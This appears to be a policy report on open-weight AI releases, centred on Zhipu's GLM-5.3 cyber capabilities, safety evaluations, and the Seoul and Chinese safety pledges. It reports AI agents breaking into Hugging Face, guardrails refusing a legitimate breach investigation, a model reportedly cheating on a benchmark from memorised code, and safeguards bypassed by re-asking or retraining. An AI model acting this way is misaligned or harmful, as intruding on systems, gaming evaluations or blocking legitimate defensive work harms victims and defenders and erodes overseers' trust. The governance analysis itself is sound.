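Subscribers could already use GLM-5.3 on Zhipu's servers during the two weeks, but its most sensitive cyber functions were open only to selected partners and verified users, under what KrASIA calls a "trusted access" programme. *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), describes three layers of protection on the hosted service. The first catches abusive requests before they reach the model, the second checks a task's purpose while the model works on it, and the third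 is the model's training to refuse. Zhipu acknowledged that once the weights were public, only the third would still work and the company would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

On 17 August, within three days of the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Zhipu's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI was poorly placed to give this warning because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before.

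Zhipu also released the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, apparently before the two weeks were up. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model. Holding back the larger model does less good if the smaller one has similar skills, but DeepLearning.AI gives no cyber scores for Flash, so it is hard to tell whether its release made the delay less effective.

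Zhipu published the weights of the full GLM-5.3 model on the evening of 28 August. The news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reported the new licence terms in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Anyone may run and fine-tune the model and sell products based on it. Only organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion must go through a security review before offering the model to others as a service.

This condition has little to do with the danger that caused the delay. It applies to a handful of large cloud companies, which can filter requests and close accounts, but not to anyone who downloads the weights for private use. Zhipu may have added it for commercial reasons, since it gives Zhipu some say over large companies that might otherwise compete with it by selling its own model. In any case, the weights spread quickly. At one point the model card showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and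 37 compressed versions, which make the model easier to run.

### What the review covered, and who decided

Only the outline of the review is public. Selected security partners had access to GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions, and Zhipu described the extra two weeks as a comprehensive safety assessment. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names some of the organisations that had worked with the company on testing by the launch, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including long-hidden bugs in Android, Windows and macOS.

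That is strong evidence that the model is powerful and useful to defenders, but it doesn't show how much harm someone could do after retraining the model and removing its refusals, which is the most important question for an open release. OpenAI tried to answer that question for gpt-oss before publishing the weights. Zhipu's model card has benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but no results from the safety review and no description of a comparable worst-case test.

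The criterion for release is even less clear. Zhipu announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected to release the model unless something went badly wrong. It could have extended the review, but the public accounts mention no level of risk that would have led it to do so, and they do not say who approved the release. By contrast, Meta's framework names the two executives who assign a model's risk level, and OpenAI named the internal group that reviewed gpt-oss.

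A short delay can still help if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Anthropic had the same aim in April, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis of Zhipu's model. Anthropic could keep its restriction for as long as it liked, while Zhipu's partners had a two-week head start. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, so two weeks was probably too short for many of the repairs.

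### GLM-5.3 after the release

Two governments later ran ExploitBench on the published weights and got results close to or above Zhipu's own. The figures for Japan and for CAISI's test of GLM-5.3 come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Scoring of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 24.4% | 54.4% | Combined three results for each task |
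| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% | One attempt at each task |
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | Best of three attempts at each task |

Japan's institute nearly missed the increase. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, worse than GLM-5.2, because it never submitted anything to the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings for how the surrounding software handles the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level in eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 reached it in none. The whole set cost about $680 to run. A developer who tests a model before release can make the same mistake and conclude that the model is harmless, but someone who downloads the weights can keep trying other settings until it works.

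The institute cautioned that it tested V8 without the barriers that a real browser puts around it, so succeeding in the test is not enough to take over a computer. It also cautioned that the flaws were publicly known, so GLM-5.3 may have seen the solutions in training. Irregular, a security research firm, found some support for this second concern. It reports in Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, that code the model remembered contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined in another test, which asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source software. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and confirmed a working attack in an isolated environment.

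In Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if people fear open ones, but it had little reason to exaggerate a rival's skill, and the government results are consistent with its result. The ExploitBench result is also one of the more important findings about how much time defenders have. In its study of GLM-5.2, the British institute had warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. An open model had matched it on this test by the end of August.

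GLM-5.3 was much further behind in multi-stage attacks. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route into a network, move between machines and recover from failures. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters report.

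Estimates of the lag disagree, perhaps partly because writing an attack is different from carrying one through. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates six to seven months, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. The British institute had found a similar spread in its own tests of GLM-5.2, which lagged less on short tasks than on long attacks.

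As for the one protection that was supposed to survive publication, the model's safeguards proved easy to bypass.

### Attackers and defenders

Zhipu presented the release as a way to help defenders. It argued in its post on X that a world whose weak points are open to attack also needs "an open shield". It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and in September it said that 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and work. Zhipu also had a commercial motive, since cybersecurity had become the first specialised field in which GLM-5.3 brought in substantial revenue.

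The best example of an open-weight model helping defenders comes from the Hugging Face breach. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face tried to use American AI models to help investigate, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can fend off millions more.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, but its experience still weakens the case against releasing them. Investigating an attack looks a lot like preparing one, so a model trained to refuse attackers will often refuse investigators too. A closed developer can try to solve this by verifying its customers and relaxing the filters for genuine defenders, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their strongest cyber models. But defenders can use a downloaded model without approval, whereas someone in the middle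 of a breach may not have time to apply for access to a closed one, and a small organisation abroad may never be approved.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". His main reason is that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. If that is right, giving both sides the same model helps the attackers first, because defenders who find a flaw still have to write a patch, test it and install it on machines that may be running life support.

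Saxe (2026), in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that criminals value privacy highly. With a model on their own machines, they could direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in with no provider watching. Some of this has begun. Days before the GLM-5.3 launch, researchers at the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Japan's institute also cites reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud servers. Neither case, as reported, involved GLM-5.3.

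In Japan's test, GLM-5.3 ran code of its own choosing in seven of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, had done so in none of them when British and American testers tried it in July. The Kimi K3 result was evidence in August that the alarm was premature, but the GLM-5.3 result weakened that evidence within a few weeks.

A writer in Lawfare, by contrast, calls keeping such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should instead improve security and prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. This advice is sensible whatever one thinks of open weights, since no developer can stop all the others from publishing. But the date of publication still matters. Even if everyone will eventually have such a model, a six-month delay gives people six more months to fix security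 flaws, and Zhipu's own decision to wait makes sense only if delay has some value.

The strongest argument for Zhipu's conduct is that it gave defenders everywhere a cheap and capable tool that they could not easily get from American companies, and the strongest argument against it is that attackers permanently gained the same tool after two weeks. The tests measure the model's skill but do not show which side will use it better. Papadatos has the better argument on timing, because Zhipu could have kept the weights private for longer and still given defenders most of the benefit through its trusted-access programme.

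### The release and the Seoul pledge

Zhipu's own publicity would make it hard for the company to argue that GLM-5.3 falls outside the commitments, which cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The company advertised GLM-5.3 as ahead of every rival on CyberGym, and Phoenix relayed figures that placed the model at the level of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Under commitment II, Zhipu should have set a threshold for severe risk. It must have had some informal limit in mind, because it delayed GLM-5.3 but not GLM-5.2. It has published no limit, though, so outsiders have nothing to check the release against, as with Mistral Large 4.

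The August delay looks most like commitment IV, which asks companies to set out in advance what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Zhipu noticed a dangerous ability, restricted access, brought in outside testers and tried to strengthen the safeguards. Those steps were reasonable, and a framework could have prescribed the same ones, but Zhipu had no condition under which it would not publish at all.

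Whether such a condition would have stopped GLM-5.3 depends on where Zhipu set it. The model would have exceeded a limit set at building working attacks on widely used software without human help, and safeguards that users can remove would not have changed that. It might not have exceeded a limit set at reliable attacks on well-defended networks, which is closer to Meta's, because it succeeded in three of 13 simulated scenarios. Arguing that the release added little marginal risk would have been of limited help. In Zhipu's own table, GLM-5.3 is 22 points ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so criminals could not simply have downloaded an equivalent, and the closed models that scored higher came with filters and identity checks.

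Zhipu did better on commitment VII, on openness, with GLM-5.3 than with GLM-5.2. It published cyber scores, admitted that the model's cyber skill had exceeded its expectations and warned that it would lose control of the weights. However, it did not include the outcome of the safety review in the model card. The commitment lets a company withhold information that would increase risk. That exception could well cover the details of particular attacks, but it is hard to see how it could cover the review's general conclusion.

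Nothing suggests that the Seoul pledge prompted any of this. Neither the model card nor the reports in which Zhipu explains the delay mention it. The company had other reasons to be careful that August. American AI agents had just caused a string of security incidents, and the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Zhipu's *Transparency* web page contains four summaries of the data used to train GLM models, but no safety framework. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such summaries, even when the weights are open, so Zhipu seems willing to produce documents for foreign readers when a law requires them.

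## Which capable open-weight developers stayed outside, and did they behave differently?

Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have released some of the world's best open-weight models without signing the Seoul commitments. None of them had published a safety framework by late 2025, but neither had any of the three Chinese companies that signed. The non-signatories' releases look much like those of Zhipu and Mistral, which both signed. In October 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from a model's training data, a precaution that neither Zhipu nor Mistral is known to have taken.

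### Who was missing from the list

The gaps in the list of signatories became obvious only after the summit. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was beating GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests. It also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who thought Tencent's Hunyuan was possibly the best open-weight model in the world, so Tencent counts as a fourth outsider. DeepSeek reached the top in January 2025 with R1. CAISI, the US testing body, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out on 6 November 2025.

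Singer reports that the people who drew up the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. He does not name the others or say how they answered, so it is unclear whether Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot declined or were never invited.

DeepSeek and Moonshot may have looked too small to invite. Specialists were already following DeepSeek, but participants in the wider American debate did not expect its success even in January 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. An official drawing up a list in the spring of 2024 had little reason to consider either company essential.

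Alibaba and Tencent were both technology giants, so size can't explain why they didn't sign. Both had invested in Zhipu, as The Hindu noted when it reported the pledge.

The developers outside the commitments had another chance to join in February 2025, when MiniMax and 01.AI signed. DeepSeek was well known in the field by then, and at the Paris summit Singer had urged more Chinese companies to join. It is unclear whether British officials asked DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot to sign then or later. DeepSeek probably did not object to safety pledges in principle, because it had signed a Chinese one six weeks earlier.

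### The Chinese pledge

On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance works closely with CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The published text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei among the signatories. It also lists Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the only companies known to have signed both these commitments and the Seoul ones.

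Moonshot did not sign, and it was not among the five more companies, mostly makers of phones and security products, that had joined by July 2025. It is therefore the only main outsider with no known pledge of either kind.

DeepSeek's position is slightly disputed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the company was conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments in July 2025. A reader commented below the article that this second round was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counts the five newcomers as additions to the original seventeen, which also suggests that DeepSeek is still bound by what it signed in 2024.

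The Chinese companies made six promises: to set up safety teams and manage risks, to test models before releasing or updating them, to protect data, to secure their infrastructure, to be open about what their models can do, and to carry out safety research. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired this pledge, because he found the wording very similar and in places identical. But the two pledges differ on the points that matter most for open weights.

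| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Manage risks internally and disclose safety measures |
| Risk limits | Thresholds for severe risk, and no deployment if safeguards fail | "Realistic" risk baselines, with no stated consequence |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before deployment | Red-team before each release or update |
| Open release | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" safety measures |
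| Security | Mainly unreleased weights | Training data, user data and infrastructure |

Of the two pledges, only the Chinese one addresses open release directly. The companies promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", and they kept this clause when they revised the text in 2025. But each company decides what is appropriate, so it could train a model to refuse harmful requests, publish the weights and consider the promise kept, even though anyone can undo that training.

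The larger difference is in what a developer has promised to do if its own tests go badly. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help someone attack a power grid, and that no safeguard would last once the weights were public. If it has signed the Seoul commitments and the risk is above its threshold, it has promised not to deploy the model. If it has signed only the Chinese pledge, it has promised to assess the risk, take appropriate measures and tell the public about potential dangers, but it could do all of that and still publish the weights.

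Singer suggests that the Chinese government did not want firm red lines while it was trying to show that it welcomed AI. Companies and investors still remembered its crackdown on the technology industry a few years before.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical and calls the pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence" with Western concerns. Part of the problem is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean both safety and security, and the official English version of 2025 uses both words for it. Companies promised to test their models in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, whereas a Seoul framework typically starts with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and this difference also supports the sceptics.

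The sceptical reading has since become somewhat weaker. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the revised text, adds a promise by companies to assess how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk scenarios. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. At the release meeting, the head of CAICT warned about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the new promise does not define the frontier fields or specify what level of risk would be too high.

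No company can be fined for breaking the Chinese pledge, but CAICT has followed up on it. It asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples of how to evaluate risk. CAICT then listed 43 common practices on its website, which Concordia AI found too generic to reveal much about any one company.

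Companies also have a reason to take the alliance seriously that the Seoul process doesn't give them. According to Singer, recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignores a voluntary text from the alliance may face a binding version later. The alliance has since led a separate set of commitments on AI agents, which thirteen companies signed in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

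DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to test their models before release and to take some precautions when they publish weights. They have not promised to publish a framework or to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI then tested the model and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

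On ExploitBench, the test built on known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than any earlier open-weight model the testers compared it with. But it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models achieved it on 20 tasks on average, with their outer safeguards switched off.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on the 32-step simulated attack from the British institute's comparison of open and closed models. It completed the whole attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run network would be considerably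 harder to attack successfully.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers did not need to remove its refusals, so publishing the weights took away less protection than it would have for a model that refused reliably.

These results made the release easier to defend. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called Kimi K3 probably the best open-weight model and took the assessment to mean it was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Moonshot had claimed it was comparable to the best American models. But the institutes called their work preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they did not report trying to fine-tune it for hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. Japan's institute later found that changing three settings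 could turn GLM-5.3's very low score into a high one.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as planned, four days after the testers' report, whereas CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the signatory Zhipu, when its weights were already public. Moonshot deserves little credit for the earlier evaluation, because there is no evidence that it arranged the testing or that a worse result would have changed its plans.

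### Less hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was more careful with its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it deliberately made worse at hacking. It introduced the model, which has about three trillion parameters, on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the environments in which the model practised tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of whether the model could find and exploit software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, and a version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro thus failed twice as often, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

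A user cannot switch this safeguard off, but a determined user can retrain the model on hacking tasks. The 9.5-point difference might then disappear, just as OpenAI's light filtering of biology data made little difference to gpt-oss after retraining. To find out, Moonshot would have to retrain both versions for hacking and compare them again.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in cybersecurity. The effect of this marginal-risk rule depends on which models the limit is based on. If closed models count, Moonshot could publish a model just behind the best American one, but the rule is much stricter if only downloadable models count.

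Moonshot may have been responding to the Chinese government. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malware, as well as restrictions on tools that find software flaws automatically. But Moonshot had to remove the data before it finished training, so it probably made the decision before the proposal appeared. It may also have been reacting to GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability had caused a lot of alarm in August.

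### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek has been more consistent than Moonshot and has said less about severe risks. It released the weights of V4-Pro, its spring 2026 flagship. Britain's AISI found V4-Pro about as good at short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the frontier when it was released.

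V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering a program, but the testers got round this by asking again. The model's low price may matter more than its refusals. One full run of the network attack cost an estimated $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although more attempts would not help with a step that V4-Pro cannot do at all.

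Alibaba's practice is less clear. An April headline in Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026) said that Alibaba's cloud division and Zhipu were turning to proprietary models while Moonshot kept releasing weights. By August, a WIRED article republished as ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) listed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max among several extremely powerful open-weight models of recent months. If both are right, Alibaba has withheld some models and released others, as Meta and Mistral have, and nothing suggests that it chose which to release on safety grounds.

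### Outsiders and signatories compared

The next table sets the three main outsiders beside the three signatories whose releases attracted the most attention.

| Developer and model | Signed in Seoul | Public framework | Severe-risk tests before release | Outside evaluation | Delay or withholding of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apollo Research tested an earlier Muse model | Ten weeks after the hosted launch; stronger models still closed |
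| Mistral, Large 4 | Yes | No | None reported | Independent cyber ranking | About three weeks; no safety reason known |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.3 | Yes | No | Yes, but no review results published | Security partners before release, governments after | Two weeks, for safety tests |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | No | No, as of late 2025 | None reported | A state institute tested earlier Qwen models | Some models apparently closed |
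| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | No | No, as of late 2025 | None reported | British government, after release | None reported |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | No | No, as of late 2025 | None reported | British and US governments, before the weights | Eleven days; no safety reason known |

Of the three signatories, Meta, Zhipu and Mistral, only Meta differs much from non-signatories such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. Zhipu did more than Moonshot before one release and less before an earlier one. Mistral has said no more about severe risks than DeepSeek.

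Four of the ten signatories with mainly open models have published a framework, compared with none of the four outsiders, counting Tencent. But all four outsiders are Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories has published one either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) found no public framework from DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba.

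China has the expertise to write a detailed AI safety framework. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that had not signed the Seoul commitments, published one with Concordia AI. It sets red lines and early warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replicating AI, and a companion report tests 18 models against them. The laboratory wrote the framework as a guide for developers in general, so it does not bind DeepSeek or Zhipu, but either company could have adapted it.

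Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives a similar result. The three signatories known for open models, Meta (1.32), Zhipu (0.88) and Mistral (0.33), average 0.84 overall. The two outsiders, Alibaba (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47), average 0.67. Anthropic came first with 2.66. Without Meta, the signatories' average falls to 0.61, slightly below the outsiders'. For risk assessment, the part of the index closest to testing before release, Meta got a D+ and the other four got an F. The index does not grade Moonshot.

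### What the comparison can't show

Even a large difference would not prove that signing had changed anyone's behaviour. Companies chose whether to sign, and those that already meant to write a framework risked the least by promising one. Their signatures would make the pledge look more effective than it was, though companies that signed to improve their reputation and had no plan to do the work could make it look less effective. The organisers also chose whom to approach, probably favouring companies that seemed important and willing.

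Fourteen open-weight developers are too few to show statistically whether signing was related to writing a framework. If the four that wrote frameworks had been picked at random, all four would have been signatories about 21% of the time.

The two groups are also not independent. Alibaba has backed both Zhipu, which signed, and Moonshot, which did not. And if the Seoul commitments inspired the Chinese pledge, as Singer believes, they may have influenced companies that never signed them. DeepSeek might then be testing its models partly because of other companies' Seoul commitments. Comparing DeepSeek with Zhipu would miss that effect, since both would have become more careful.

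Chinese regulation complicates the comparison even more, because it applies to both groups. Anyone who offers a public chatbot in China must register it with the government, and companies registered 238 AI systems in 2024, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. Registration involves tests for banned content and discrimination. The Next Web reports that Stanford researcher Graham Webster thinks Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. That would help explain why both signatories and outsiders have published so little about severe risks.

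Chinese officials have also been paying more attention to open weights. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in a government-backed plan for AI standards about the abuse of open-source models. In July 2026, according to CNAS (2026), the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to a ban on public release. Two of these companies are outsiders and one is a signatory, so the ministry apparently did not treat signatories differently.

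Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a tiered system in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Under such a system, the state would treat a model according to its capability, regardless of what its developer had signed abroad.

Chinese officials have so far not stopped the major releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that they did not see an unacceptable risk in the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Chinese laboratory leaders said in the summer of 2026 that they felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), though they may have been reluctant to say anything else in public. If their account is accurate,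 Zhipu's delay in August and Moonshot's data removal in October look more like the companies' own decisions. It is still hard to attribute either one to the Seoul pledge, since Moonshot never signed it.

### A better comparison

A fairer test would compare companies that were alike before one of them signed. MiniMax and Moonshot are a promising pair, because both are Chinese start-ups that release the weights of their main models and only MiniMax signed, in February 2025. A researcher could compare both companies' releases before and after that date. If only MiniMax had started to publish severe-risk tests, signing would be a plausible reason. However, MiniMax had also signed the Chinese pledge six weeks earlier, which would make the effect of Seoul hard to isolate. MiniMax had still not published a framework in early 2026, so any effect would have to appear in its testing or in how it released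 its models.

It would also help to know which companies the organisers approached in 2024. A refusal is some evidence of a company's attitude to the pledge, but companies that were never asked are a better guide to what signatories would have done without it. The British and South Korean governments could easily publish a list of the companies approached.

The researcher would then need the same tests for every company, with the results published by name. CAICT has already done most of this work. In July 2025 it reported on the safety of 15 models (two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu) and rated nine medium risk and only four lower, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Only Zhipu had signed in Seoul, so the data could show whether its models were any safer. But CAICT withheld the names in most of the results, so outsiders cannot tell which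 company's models did worst.

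## Did anyone free-ride on the pledge?

Companies that hadn't signed the Seoul pledge won a large share of the open-weight model market after 2024, but there is little evidence that they did so because signatories held back. There is much clearer evidence that some signatories failed to keep their commitments. The closest case of one company profiting from another's restraint came in August 2026 and involved two signatories, Zhipu and Anthropic.

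### Safety as a public good

A public good, such as clean air, is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Free-riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to provide it. If AI companies hold back models that would help criminals hack into hospitals, everyone is safer, including rivals that held nothing back. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the restraint to others.

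How tempting it is to free-ride depends on how contributions combine. Economists traditionally assumed that they add up, as when each extra volunteer clears a bit more of a beach. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew attention to goods that work differently. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines what everybody gets, just as the weakest link determines the strength of a chain. With a best-shot good, only the best effort counts, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide additive goods more than weakest-link goods, and best-shot goods most of all. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for the theory in experiments.

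Restraint on open release is close to a weakest-link good. A criminal who wants help with hacking will download the most capable model available, so it makes little difference how many similar models other companies kept private. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 shortened whatever advantage an American company could have gained by withholding a comparable model.

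### Five developers

Suppose five developers each finish an equally dangerous model. A developer that publishes its weights gains 2 units from new customers and prestige. Once any model is public, each of the five suffers 5 units of harm, for instance from attacks on its own systems and a backlash against the industry. Further releases add no harm, because criminals need only one model.

A harm such as spam, by contrast, builds up gradually. Each release lowers every developer's payoff by 1, so five releases again lower it by 5. The table shows one developer's payoff, depending on what the other four do.

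| Others that release | One release does all the harm: hold back | One release does all the harm: release | Each release adds harm: hold back | Each release adds harm: release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | 0 | +1 |
| One | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| All four | −5 | −3 | −4 | −3 |

When each release adds harm, a developer is always 1 unit better off releasing. All five release and end up at −3, although they would have had 0 if they had all held back. This is the textbook free-rider problem. But even a lone company that holds back spares each of the others 1 unit of harm.

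When a single release does all the harm, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other four hold back, a developer would lose 3 by releasing, so it holds back too. Once anyone has released, holding back protects nobody and forgoes a gain of 2. The group can therefore settle at 0 each or at −3 each, and a single release is enough to move it from the first outcome to the second. The developer that releases first isn't really free-riding on the others' restraint, because its release destroys the safety that their restraint had provided.

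The good outcome is more fragile in practice because most of the harm from a misused model falls on the public. If each developer bore only 1 unit of harm instead of 5, it would gain by releasing its model no matter what the others did. Commey makes the same point about real companies, which can win users, undercut a rival's product or establish a standard by releasing weights, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

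The gain from releasing may also be larger when nobody else releases. If having the only downloadable model were worth 6 units instead of 2, a lone release would leave the developer at +1 even after subtracting the full harm. It would profit from the others' restraint by taking the customers they turned away, at least until they responded by releasing too. A developer outside the Seoul pledge could have free-ridden this way.

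Real restraint does more good than the example suggests, because a second dangerous model can add to the harm of the first, and even a delay gives defenders time to prepare.

### Did outsiders win customers that signatories gave up?

Developers that hadn't signed the pledge gained users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mainly through Hugging Face downloads. In March 2025 American models led Chinese ones, with 177 million cumulative downloads to 97 million. A year later Chinese models led, with 1.15 billion to 723 million. The Chinese total includes the signatories Zhipu and MiniMax, but Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of it. Qwen had passed Meta's Llama in September 2025.

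Download counts are a rough guide to use, since automated systems often download the same small model repeatedly. But traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, shows an even sharper change. Meta's share of open-model use there fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later. These figures cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Meta model made the list. By January 2026, DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi, neither of which had signed, led the market. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted 227 million for Meta that year, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

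This would be free-riding only if signatories gave something up because of the pledge, and the timing makes that unlikely. According to Lambert and Brand, the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in quality late in 2024, when Meta was still releasing the weights of its strongest models. Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month that Alibaba published Qwen 3. It did not close its best model until a year later, seven months after Qwen had passed Llama. Lambert and Brand offer the simpler explanation that people who use open models tend to pick the best one, so a small lead in quality can become a large lead in use.

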